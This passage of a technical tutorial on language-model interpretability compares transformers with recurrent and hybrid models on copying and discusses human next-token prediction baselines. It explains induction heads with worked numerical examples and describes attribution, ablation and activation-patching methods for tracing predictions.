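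Two of the smaller gated models, Hyena and RWKV, were slightly better than the transformer on the other tokens, so they fell behind only on the rare repeats. A convolution model without gating was much worse than the transformer on both groups, and rare repeats explained only 40% of the gap. Size didn't make up for the lack of attention, since on the rare repeats a transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41, against 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

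These results are strong evidence that attention matters for copying, but they don't identify the heads involved. The 82% applies to the gap between two kinds of model, not to everything a transformer does well.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, made a similar comparison with larger and newer models. They scored the same text with Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights, and Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size summary from one position to the next. The two models had nearly the same tokenizer, data and training recipe.

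The hybrid predicted tokens better than the transformer overall. Its average gain was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "of" and "the". On tokens that completed a repeated sequence, the gain shrank as the sequence got longer and was close to zero for long repeats.

A researcher who took the transformer as the baseline and looked only for large gains would therefore find almost no copying in the hybrid. Both models can continue a long repeat because both have attention, so the subtraction cancels this shared ability.

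Li and Merrill also compared three models with a billion weights each. A purely recurrent model and a transformer had roughly the same average loss late in training, but the recurrent model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than the models with attention on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five. It made up the difference on content words that could not be copied. *Zoology* reported much larger gaps between gated models and transformers, from 0.65 to 1.14 nats. Its models, training and rule for choosing tokens were different, so the smaller gap here doesn't show that recurrent models have nearly caught up at copying.

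### People as the baseline

A researcher who reads through a model's predictions and finds one surprising is comparing it with what they could have predicted themselves. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people predict tokens by having sixty people read web text one token at a time and guess each next token before seeing it.

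The human participants guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, so some of the difference may have come from the unfamiliar way the tokenizer cuts up text. That filter also drops many rare names, which models may predict better than people do.

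Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, while a gain requires a probability, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues got around this by showing people two candidates, the true next token and one drawn from GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights. People stated how likely one was compared with the other. If r(x) is the person's probability for token x divided by their probability for the true token, then

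probability of the true token = 1 ÷ (sum of r(x) over all tokens)

A few likely tokens make up most of this sum, so the researchers could estimate it from a small number of candidates sampled from GPT-2, each weighted by the inverse of its GPT-2 probability.

By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2 Small. The figure is rough, because participants could choose only 11 answers between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at stating probabilities would get a high loss even if they were good at predicting text, but the sampling method tends to underestimate the loss. It is safer to conclude only that people's loss is high than to rely on the exact figure.

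*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) separate two advantages. Models retain far more of their training text, such as the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and they have near-perfect access to the earlier words of the current text. Only the second advantage would help a model predict an invented surname.

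Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, ran an experiment that helps tell them apart. They showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories, repeated each passage one to three times, and occasionally asked for the next word. GPT-2 Small predicted the same words. In one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy on each word and people's fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

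People improved a little with each repeat, while GPT-2 became almost perfect after seeing a passage once. Knowledge from training can't explain the change, because the words were the same each time. The low correlations are partly due to the model's near-perfect score, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, so the jump in accuracy is better evidence of copying.

Psychologists have collected a larger set of human predictions with the cloze task, in which people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. Jacobs and Grobol used answers to 3,085 such sentences, with at least 100 answers for each. With 100 answers, the lowest probability above zero that a word can have is 0.01. A word that nobody gives has a probability of zero, which makes the gain infinite again. Nair and Oh (2026) present evidence in *Clozing the Gap* that this coarseness is one reason model probabilities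 predict reading effort better than cloze answers do. Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably comparing two unlikely words would take many millions of participants.

Models sometimes give likely words less probability than people do. When three quarters of people gave the same answer, the largest Pythia model that Jacobs and Grobol tested gave it a probability of about 0.25, a gain of −1.1 nats. The sentences were short and written for experiments, and the answers show what people would say, not what came next in a real text. Cloze data can therefore help reveal an odd prediction, but it's a poor baseline for ranking millions of tokens.

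### Word endings and memorised passages

With a weak baseline, the easy later pieces of a long word can show large gains. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "Constantinople" into "Con", "stant", "in" and "ople". A bigram model predicts from "in" alone and might give "ople" a probability of 0.0001. If the language model gives it 0.99, the gain is 9.2 nats, slightly more than for "drick" in the table, even though the language model only had to complete a word it learned in training.

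A 4-gram baseline would remove most of this gain. Researchers can also score only the first piece of each word, or add up the gains on all its pieces and treat the word as one prediction. Li and Merrill kept the pieces but recorded whether each token was a whole word or came at the start, middle or end of one. They used regression to adjust for this and for the token's frequency, position in the text, difficulty and whether it repeated something earlier. The hybrid's larger advantage on content words remained after these adjustments.

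Memorised passages are harder to spot. Oh and Linzen cite the Declaration of Independence as a text that models have likely memorised, and note that a handful of exposures is sometimes enough. A memorised text can produce large gains over n-gram models, people and earlier checkpoints on every kind of token.

Comparing the model with two baselines, a bigram model and the same model given a shortened context, helps show whether a prediction relies on distant text. If a token has a large gain over the bigram model and almost none over the shortened context, the prediction is more likely to come from memory or nearby words. For example, once a few words have identified a famous passage, the model can continue it from memory, so removing the distant text should make little difference. If both gains are large, the model probably used something further back.

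Shlegeris and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing a model's accuracy on text from its training set with its accuracy on held-out text. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights predicted 54.5% of tokens correctly in the training text and 54.7% in the held-out text, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the average result. It could still explain the largest gains, because a few memorised passages would barely move the average but could fill the top of a list of tokens ranked by gain.

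### Luck in the largest gains

Some tokens would have large gains even if the baseline were the better predictor. Suppose the baseline's probabilities are exactly right. At any position, consider the tokens to which the model gives at least e^g times the baseline's probability, where g is a gain in nats. The model's probabilities for these tokens add up to at most 1, so the baseline's add up to at most e^(−g). The chance that one of these tokens comes next is therefore at most e^(−g).

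For a gain of 9.1 nats, the limit is about 1 in 9,000, which allows about 1,100 tokens in a sample of 10 million to reach that gain by chance. A model could get near this limit only by often giving high probabilities to tokens that rarely come next. It would lose on most of the other positions, and its average gain would be zero or negative, but a list of the largest gains would not show those losses.

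Researchers should therefore use the top of the list to form a hypothesis and test it on fresh text. If many of the best predictions are surnames after "Mrs.", they can collect every position after "Mrs." in new documents and average the gains, including those where a different surname came next. The rule for collecting positions should use only the text before the token, so that the model's mistakes stay in the sample. If the average gain was 7 nats among the selected tokens and is 2 nats on the new text, 2 nats is the better estimate of the model's gain in that situation.

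Ten million tokens also provide far fewer than ten million independent observations. A software licence pasted into hundreds of files can produce thousands of large gains that all have the same cause. Olsson and colleagues avoided this by taking each token from a different piece of text. A researcher who needs more tokens can first average the gains within each document, so that a long licence counts no more than a short email.

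## How induction heads continue repeated text

Repeated names often have some of the largest gains over a bigram model. The usual explanation is a circuit of two attention heads in different layers, which Elhage and colleagues found by analyzing a two-layer model without MLPs.

In the running example, the circuit predicts the second "ley" in two steps.

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "Durs". It adds a vector to the residual stream that marks this position as coming after "Durs".
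2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark, which holds "ley". It copies the token and raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

The previous-token head stores information at each token, such as "Mrs", about the token before it. Most of this information has no later effect.

The induction head attends directly to "ley", rather than attending to the first "Durs" and then moving one position to the right. It can match "ley" with "Durs" only because of the mark that the previous-token head left in the earlier layer. Someone who looked only at where the induction head attends would miss the previous-token head's part in the prediction.

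If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends mostly to the start of the text, where these models have a special marker. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

### The attention score and the output

Let t(j) be the token at position j and e(t) the embedding of token t. If we ignore position information, layer normalisation and all the other heads, the residual stream after the previous-token head is

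x(j) = e(t(j)) + P e(t(j−1))

Here P is the previous-token head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. It puts the preceding token and the current token in different directions of the residual stream, so a later head can read each separately.

The induction head multiplies x(i) by its query matrix W_Q and x(j) by its key matrix W_K. Its attention score from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) ÷ √d

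where d is the number of entries in the key. Because x(j) is a sum, the key is one too:

key at j = W_K e(t(j)) + W_K P e(t(j−1))

The first part depends on the token at j and the second on the token before it. In an induction head, the second part does most of the work, and the query depends mainly on the current token. The score is then roughly

score(i, j) ≈ (W_Q e(t(i))) · (W_K P e(t(j−1))) ÷ √d

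This is large when t(i) and t(j−1) are the same token. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j). The head's direct effect on the logits is

change in logits at i = sum over j of A(i, j) × W_U W_O W_V x(j)

When the head attends to "ley" at position j, the value matrix W_V, the output matrix W_O and the unembedding W_U act in that order, and the largest entry in the result is the one for "ley". The head uses the token before "ley" to find position j, then copies "ley" itself.

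### From a score to a probability

In an invented example of how these steps change a prediction, the text is "Mr Durs ley Mrs Durs", with a start marker in front and the full stops left out. Each key has four entries, which stand for the preceding tokens "Durs", "Mr", "Mrs" and "ley" in that order. The query at the second "Durs" is (4, 0, 0, 0).

| Position | Token | Key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
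| 1 | Start marker | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.018 |
| 2 | Mr | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | Durs | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | ley | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.973 |
| 5 | Mrs | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | Durs | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.002 |

The score for "ley" is 4 × 3 ÷ √4 = 6. The start marker matches every query weakly, so the head attends to it when nothing else matches.

Suppose that full attention to "ley" would add 5 to its logit. With 97.3% of its attention on "ley", the head adds 4.86, which multiplies the odds of "ley" by about 129. If the rest of the model gave "ley" a probability of 0.05, the odds rise from 0.053 to 6.8 and the probability rises to 0.87. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.14 nats.

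An invented surname needs a larger logit increase. If "drick" starts at a probability of 0.0001, this head raises it only to about 0.013, and reaching 0.90 would require adding 11.4 to its logit. Several induction heads can supply that together because their outputs add up in the residual stream.

### Why one layer isn't enough

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has marked the positions, so the key at "ley" depends only on "ley" and where it stands in the text. Compare two texts made from invented names:

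Zel | drick | met | Mal | ford | . | Zel

Mal | drick | met | Zel | ford | . | Zel

Copying should give "drick" in the first text and "ford" in the second. But "drick" and "ford" are in the same positions in both texts, and the current token is the same, so a one-layer head divides its attention between them in the same proportion each time. It therefore can't attend more to the correct token in both texts.

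Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note a theoretical exception in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. A single layer can do the task if the model's vectors are exponentially larger, which makes it of little practical use.

Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, the key at each position is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

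new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j−1)

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns in training. If s is 0.1, nine tenths of the key at "ley" comes from "Durs". Suppose a query from "Durs" would score 6 against an ordinary "Durs" key and 0 against the others. With smeared keys, it scores 5.4 against "ley" and 0.6 against either "Durs", so one head can do the whole search.

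Early in training, models with more than one layer abruptly get better at using earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models never do, but the one-layer model with smeared keys did. The two-layer model with smeared keys made this improvement sooner than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way.

This is good evidence that one-layer models lack only access to the preceding token in the key. It is weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may develop alongside this one. The smeared-key models had only one or two layers, and each was trained once.

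### Two scores on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues relied on repeated random tokens because finding the circuit in the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. An induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

Aoyama and colleagues give a compact formula for the first. If a sequence of n random tokens appears twice in a row, then

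prefix-matching score = (1 ÷ n) × sum of A(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

With n = 3, the text is "a b c a b c". At position 4, the second "a", the formula counts the attention to position 2, the first "b". Aoyama and colleagues used n = 50. A head that always put all its attention on the right position would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

To calculate the copying score, Olsson and colleagues passed a head's output through the unembedding to measure its direct effect on the logits. They subtracted the average effect, set negative values to zero, and found the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample. They then rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1.

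A head needs high scores for both prefix matching and copying. In a 40-layer model, one head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helped with translation, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it excludes any effect the head's output has through later layers.

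The test is easy to run on public models. Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads mostly in the middle and later layers. He then used two consecutive copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as input. In the clearest heads, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed the same token in the first.

High scores don't show how a head finds the right position. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this method, an earlier head at the second "Durs" attends to the first "Durs" and copies its position. The induction head then attends one position later. This changes the query instead of the key, but would produce the same scores.

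### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues also tested for induction without running the model on any text. Multiplying a head's matrices together gives a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix. Each column of M shows how attending to one token changes the logits of all the tokens. In a copying head, attending to a token should usually raise that token's own logit, but M has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarised it with its eigenvalues.

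An eigenvalue λ of M is a number for which some combination of tokens v satisfies Mv = λv. When λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The summary is

eigenvalue score = sum of the eigenvalues ÷ sum of their absolute values

which runs from −1 to 1. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score is near 0.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and each token raises its own logit by 3 and the other's by 1. The eigenvalues are 4 and 2, so the score is 1. If each token instead raises only the other's logit, by 3, the eigenvalues are 3 and −3, so the score is 0.

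The score can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Suppose the table is

| Change in logit | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | −3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the maximum, yet attending to token 1 lowers that token's logit. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence that a head copies on average, but they don't guarantee that it copies every token.

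Copying alone doesn't make a head an induction head either, since 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied by this test but none could do induction. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied the same test to the matrix a head uses for its search, which compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. The induction heads in their two-layer model scored very high on both tests.

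The researchers had first selected these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, which risks circularity. But a strong connection could just as easily have favoured different tokens as identical ones, and it was unrelated to whether the heads copied. Olsson and colleagues later found that the eigenvalue measures agreed well with the behavioural scores in small models without MLPs.

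### When the circuit forms

Olsson and colleagues found the window of 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in their larger models. In their small models, induction heads formed between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The change is large enough to leave a bump in the average loss curve. It also appeared at the same stage in small models trained only on books, so it didn't depend on one collection of text.

The dates for the larger models are rough because each model had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, and each checkpoint came after about twice as many training steps as the one before. The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, which show the change much more clearly.

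Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends heavily on how much text the model processes at each update of its weights. They trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens in each sequence), and fitted the formula

tokens before induction heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predicted points at which induction heads form correlated with the observed points at 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Larger batches produce the heads in fewer updates but use more text. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a batch of 16 puts their formation at about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens, while a batch of 512 puts it at about 780 updates and 407 million tokens.

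The formula gives too low a token count for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, so the formula predicts that induction heads form at roughly 0.4 billion tokens. They formed at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also used shorter training contexts and dated the heads from when the prefix-matching score began to rise.

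The text has to reward copying too. Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repeated pairs:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where A was followed by some B the first time.
- Reliability is how often B follows again.

They trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped. In both cases 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair, but copying would have been wrong more often in the second.

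They summarised the boundary as

reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

This gives a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. The curve is approximate, since heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3 when the frequency was 0.1. It also came from text with contexts of only 64 tokens, so the exact values may not hold for ordinary training.

On natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. On artificial data, Lieberum found that a model could easily learn induction with a context of 4 tokens. The limit therefore seems to come from how rarely natural text repeats itself within a short context, rather than from the architecture.

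*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the whole run. The researchers also replaced influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from earlier or later in training. These replacements worked better than random samples, whichever stage they came from. Both results are evidence that the abrupt change did not happen because the model had just met some especially instructive text.

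The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. The researchers conclude that the circuit builds up steadily and appears once the model has trained on enough tokens. However, the window lasted only 100 steps, and the model had already trained for 1,400. Masking most of the text from the start of training would be a harder test.

More frequent checkpoints also show the order of events. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a model with 14 million weights, saved every 100 steps for its first 20,000 training steps. The researchers made small random changes to the weights and measured which tokens' losses rose and fell together. The heads that became induction heads began to score higher just before the losses on repeated groups of tokens began to rise and fall together. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found that a model's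 accuracy on repeated tokens jumps shortly after the heads' scores do. We would expect this order if the heads cause the better predictions, though timing alone can't prove that they do.

### Several earlier continuations

A head that matches only the current token cannot choose between two different tokens that followed it earlier in the text. For example, the opening of *Harry Potter* contains both " Dursley" and " Dursleys". In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the last token of " Dursleys" is "leys". If the tokenizer splits the singular at the same place, "urs" comes before both "ley" and "leys".

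By the second " The Dursleys", the singular has appeared three times and the plural once. All four continuations have the same mark, so the head gives three quarters of its attention to "ley" and one quarter to "leys". If full attention adds 5 to a logit, "ley" gains 3.75 and "leys" only 1.25. The head therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong ending over the right one by about 12, although the wrong ending was only three times as common.

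Matching more tokens solves this. The word "The" came before the earlier plural but not before the singulars. Suppose a match that extends back to "The" adds 2 to the attention score. The plural then gets 71% of the attention instead of 25%, and the head favours "leys".

Real induction heads can match more than one token, even in models with only two layers. In a correction to their paper, Elhage and colleagues report that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also rely on an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found heads in two-layer models that use the last two tokens to find what came next. This fits the result that "leys" became much easier to predict once induction heads had formed.

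Sometimes the earlier text doesn't determine what comes next, and the best a model can do is weigh the continuations by how often each occurred. Aoyama and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Edelman and colleagues, who trained models on sequences of two to eight symbols, with new rules each time for which symbol followed which. The models first learned to count single symbols in the context, then pairs. They formed induction heads that attended to every earlier continuation, and their predictions became as good as pair counts allow. The task is much simpler than predicting English, but the experiment shows that dividing attention can be the right response when a repeated symbol has had different continuations.

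### When the repetition ends

An induction head also promotes the old continuation when the new text continues differently. If a passage contains "of number four" and later "of number nine", the head still promotes "four" after the second "of number".

Suppose the rest of the model gives each number a probability of 0.05 and the head adds 4.86 to the logit of "four", as in the worked case. The probability of "nine" falls to 0.0067, so the loss on "nine" rises from 3.0 to 5.0 nats. When the head copies the right token, the loss falls by 2.9 nats, so the head lowers the average loss if it is right more than about 41% of the time.

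The mistake should usually last for one token. Once "nine" is in the text, the head searches for an earlier "nine", and if there isn't one, it attends to the start marker again. Matching more tokens doesn't prevent the mistake, because the tokens before "nine" are the same as those before the earlier "four". It may make the mistake worse by concentrating more attention on "four".

The " Mrs Potter" error has this form. Olsson and colleagues describe the change in predictions as similar across all their models, so deeper models also made this kind of error when the heads formed.

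Deeper models have more layers that can correct a mistaken copy. In small models without MLPs, the induction heads are in the last layer, so no later layer can change what they write. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads are in the first half. Models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that search like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they find. These heads could suppress a mistaken copy, but Olsson and colleagues did not explain their purpose.

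### A word split into different tokens

An induction head can completely fail to detect a repeated word if the word is split into different tokens the second time. For example, " Ralph" may first appear as one token and later as "R" and "alph". At "R", the head attends to positions that follow an earlier "R". The position after the first " Ralph" records the whole name as its previous token, so it doesn't match, and the head adds almost nothing to the prediction.

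The one-layer heads that link " Ralph" to its fragments can fill this gap, but they can't do so for an invented name. Replacing "Ralph" with "Zeldrick" and changing only whether a space comes before the name would distinguish the two mechanisms.

Some changes of form are probably easier for induction heads to handle. If a word is a single token both with and without its leading space, a head that matches similar embeddings can still find the earlier use. Scherlis found that the copying part of the induction heads in his two-layer model also raised the scores of tokens with related meanings. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that match text with a similar meaning or role. Their examples were translations and sentence templates, though, which don't test whether a head can match one token to the first fragment of the same word.

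## Tracing one prediction back to attention heads and neurons

A head that scores well on repeated random tokens can copy, but the score doesn't prove that the head produced a particular prediction in ordinary text. To find out what did, a researcher can start at one token's logit and work backwards. Suppose a small transformer reads

Mr. Zeldrick smiled. Mrs. Zel

and gives "drick" a high probability. The surname and the measurements on this model are invented.

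### Choosing a wrong answer

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the researcher first picks a wrong answer to compare with. Another plausible surname ending, such as "ford", is a good choice. If the logit of "drick" is 14.0 and the logit of "ford" is 8.5, the logit difference is 5.5, and the model assigns "drick" about 245 times the probability of "ford".

The choice of wrong answer determines which components the trace can find. Comparing "drick" with "ford" cancels out the effect of any component that favours surname endings in general, which suits a study of copying. Comparing "drick" with "smiled" would include that effect, along with everything else that distinguishes names from verbs.

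The logit difference is also more sensitive than the loss when the model is confident. Suppose removing a head lowers the difference from 5.5 to 3.4. If "drick" and "ford" were the only possible tokens, the probability of "drick" would fall from 0.996 to 0.968 and the loss would rise by only 0.03 nats, even though the odds would fall to about an eighth of their original value.

### Splitting the difference among components

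Direct logit attribution divides the logit difference among the components that wrote to the final position. Let c(k) be the output of component k at that position, and let u be the unembedding vector for "drick" minus the one for "ford". Let σ be the number by which the last layer normalisation divides the residual stream. Apart from a constant,

logit difference = sum over components of (c(k) · u) ÷ σ

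The normalisation's other steps are linear, so u can absorb them. In the example, the result might be:

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Induction head A | +3.8 |
| Induction head B, in a later layer | +2.1 |
| All MLPs | +0.6 |
| All other heads | +0.2 |
| Previous-token head | 0.0 |
| Embedding of "Zel" | −0.3 |
| Suppressing head, in the last layer | −0.9 |
| Total | 5.5 |

The suppressing head lowers the logit of the token that the induction heads promote.

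We calculated these numbers with σ held fixed, but removing head A would change σ. If σ were 5% smaller without head A, every other contribution would be about 5% larger. The table therefore gives head A's share of this prediction, which can differ from how much the prediction would change if we removed the head.

The previous-token head's contribution in the table is exactly zero because the sum at the final position doesn't include what the head wrote at the first "drick", which was that the token before was "Zel". This output affects the prediction only by changing where heads A and B attend, and the table attributes everything A and B write as a result to those two heads.

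Direct logit attribution therefore finds only the last step of a circuit. It works best in late layers, where a component has few indirect ways to influence the output. In a model without MLPs, the heads in the last layer can influence the output only directly.

### Reading attention patterns

The next step is to see where head A attends. Its output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution also splits by position:

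contribution from position j = A(i, j) × (W_O W_V x(j)) · u ÷ σ

Suppose head A gives 90% of its attention to the first "drick", and that position supplies 3.7 of the 3.8. The 3.7 is better evidence than the attention weight alone, because a head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it, as induction heads do with the start marker.

Even so, x(j) contains everything earlier layers wrote at "drick", which may include information about Mr. Zeldrick or the sentence. The attention pattern doesn't show which part the head used. Barez and colleagues trace the debate over whether attention explains a model's behaviour back to 2019.

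Attention heads that look idle can also carry information about position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes three early heads in GPT-2 Small that attend mainly to the start marker at 90% to 100% of positions. These heads look idle because the marker's value vector is the same everywhere. But the exact amount of attention they give the marker changes smoothly along the text, and their output changes with it. Later heads can use this output to determine how far into the text a token is.

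### Removing a head

Ablation tests whether the prediction depends on head A. The researcher replaces the head's output, runs the rest of the model, and measures the logit difference again. Three replacements are common.

The simplest way to remove a head's effect is to set its output to zero. This also removes the part of the output that is the same on every text, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to copying. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps that constant part, but the average may be a vector the head never produces. Resampling replaces the output with the head's output from another passage. This is realistic but may make the model more likely to predict a name from that passage, so the researcher should average the results over many passages.

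Suppose zero ablation of the head lowers the logit difference from 5.5 to 2.9, mean ablation lowers it to 3.4, and resampling lowers it to 3.3. All three results suggest that the head matters. If one method had left the difference at 5.5, the researcher would need to explain why before drawing a conclusion.

A more careful average takes the current passage into account. Adler and colleagues used 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text to measure each head's average attention from one kind of token to another. From these averages they predicted what a head would output given the tokens in a passage, regardless of their order. They call this prediction the mean field.

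They then replaced the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small with its mean field. The loss rose by 9.19 nats on sequences of random tokens with a repeated part and by 2.36 nats on ordinary web text, but fell by 0.82 nats on random tokens with no repeat. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the replacement removed most of what the model gains by copying. This experiment can't show which heads are responsible because it changed all of them at once.

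A large effect from a single component can be just as uninformative. Removing the first MLP in GPT-2 Small ruins the model's performance in general, so a worse prediction of one copied token would be little evidence about copying.

### When later components compensate

Head A's contribution in the table is 3.8. If its average contribution is 0.1, mean ablation should lower the logit difference by 3.7, but the measured drop was only 2.1. The missing 1.6 is due to self-repair, in which later components change their outputs and so make up for part of the loss.

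Running direct logit attribution again on the ablated model shows where the 1.6 came from. Suppose head B's contribution rose from 2.1 to 2.9, and the suppressing head's rose from −0.9 to −0.2 because "drick" was no longer as strongly favoured. Those changes account for 1.5, and the other 0.1 came from a smaller σ, which made the remaining contributions slightly larger.

Researchers found this behaviour in GPT-2 Small when they studied how it chooses between two people's names. After they removed the heads that copied the correct name, backup heads took over. Adler and colleagues later ranked the model's 144 heads by how far their outputs on web text differed from the mean field, and two of the backup heads were in the top twenty. These two heads therefore seem to have a function in ordinary text besides replacing other heads.

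A small effect under ablation thus doesn't prove that a head contributes little. One remedy is to hold every later component at its original output while removing the head, which recovers the full effect of 3.7. Another is to remove heads together. If removing A has an effect of 2.1, removing B has an effect of 1.3 and removing both has an effect of 4.8, then each head partly compensates when only the other is removed.

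### Patching between matched prompts

Ablation doesn't show what information a head carries. Activation patching can, using two prompts that differ in one detail:

Mr. Zeldrick smiled. Mrs. Zel

Mr. Zelford smiled. Mrs. Zel

Suppose the logit of "drick" minus the logit of "ford" is 5.5 on the first prompt and −5.1 on the second. The researcher runs the second prompt but replaces one internal value with its value from the first. The effect is

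restored share = (patched difference − second difference) ÷ (first difference − second difference)

If patching head A's output at the final position raises the difference from −5.1 to 1.2, the restored share is 6.3 ÷ 10.6, or 59%. Head A therefore carries much of the information about which surname came earlier.

Patching the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time shows how this information moves through the model. In the first layers, patching the second piece of Mr. Zeldrick's name restores almost the whole difference, because nearly all of the information is there. After the last layer, only patching the final position has an effect. The shift from one position to the other happens at the layers that contain heads A and B.

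Patching a value from the first run into the second tests whether that value is enough to bring "drick" back, while patching from the second run into the first tests whether the prediction depends on the original value. If either induction head could produce the prediction alone, each would look important in the first test and unimportant in the second.

Patching the previous-token head with this pair would restore nothing. It writes that the preceding token was "Zel" in both prompts, so the patch replaces a vector with an almost identical one. To find this head, the researcher needs prompts in which the tokens before the two endings differ, such as the pair that showed why a single layer can't do induction:

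Zel | drick | met | Mal | ford | . | Zel

Mal | drick | met | Zel | ford | . | Zel

Suppose the logit difference is 5.0 in the first run and −5.0 in the second. If the researcher patches the previous-token head's outputs at "drick" and "ford" from the first run into the second, the induction heads in the second run attend to "drick", and the difference rises to 3.0. Patching this head restores 80% of the gap between the runs, even though its direct logit attribution score was zero.

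### Patching a single path

The previous-token head's output can reach every later component, so we can't tell from the 80% which of them used it. Path patching changes the output for only one of those components.

1. Run both prompts and store every component's output.
2. In the second prompt, recompute head A's keys as if the previous-token head had written what it wrote in the first prompt.
3. Keep head A's queries and values as they were, so that only its attention changes.
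4. Let head A's new output pass through the later layers and measure the logit difference.

Suppose the path through head A's keys restores 60%, the path through head B's keys restores 20%, and the paths through their queries and values restore almost nothing. An induction circuit should produce this pattern, because the previous-token head acts by changing the keys. The shares for separate paths need not add up to the share restored by all the paths together, since later components respond to the combination.

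The number of runs grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has three possible paths, through the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 paths before counting MLPs or positions.

Patching whole heads takes less compute, but Adler and colleagues still needed 448 patched runs per prompt to test all 448 heads of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They compared this with ranking heads by how far their outputs on a task's prompts differ from the mean field. The ranking takes only one run per prompt. For each task, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals, they selected ten heads by each method. The two selections shared four to seven heads in GPT-J, but only two or three in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model. Neither selection worked better on every task. The heads a researcher identifies as important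 can therefore depend heavily on the search method.

### Estimating patches with gradients

A gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes when an internal value changes slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradients for all internal values at once. The effect of a patch is then approximately

estimated effect = (value in first run − value in second run) · gradient in second run

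Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of each individual patch. The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the original and patched values, which is often false in attention.

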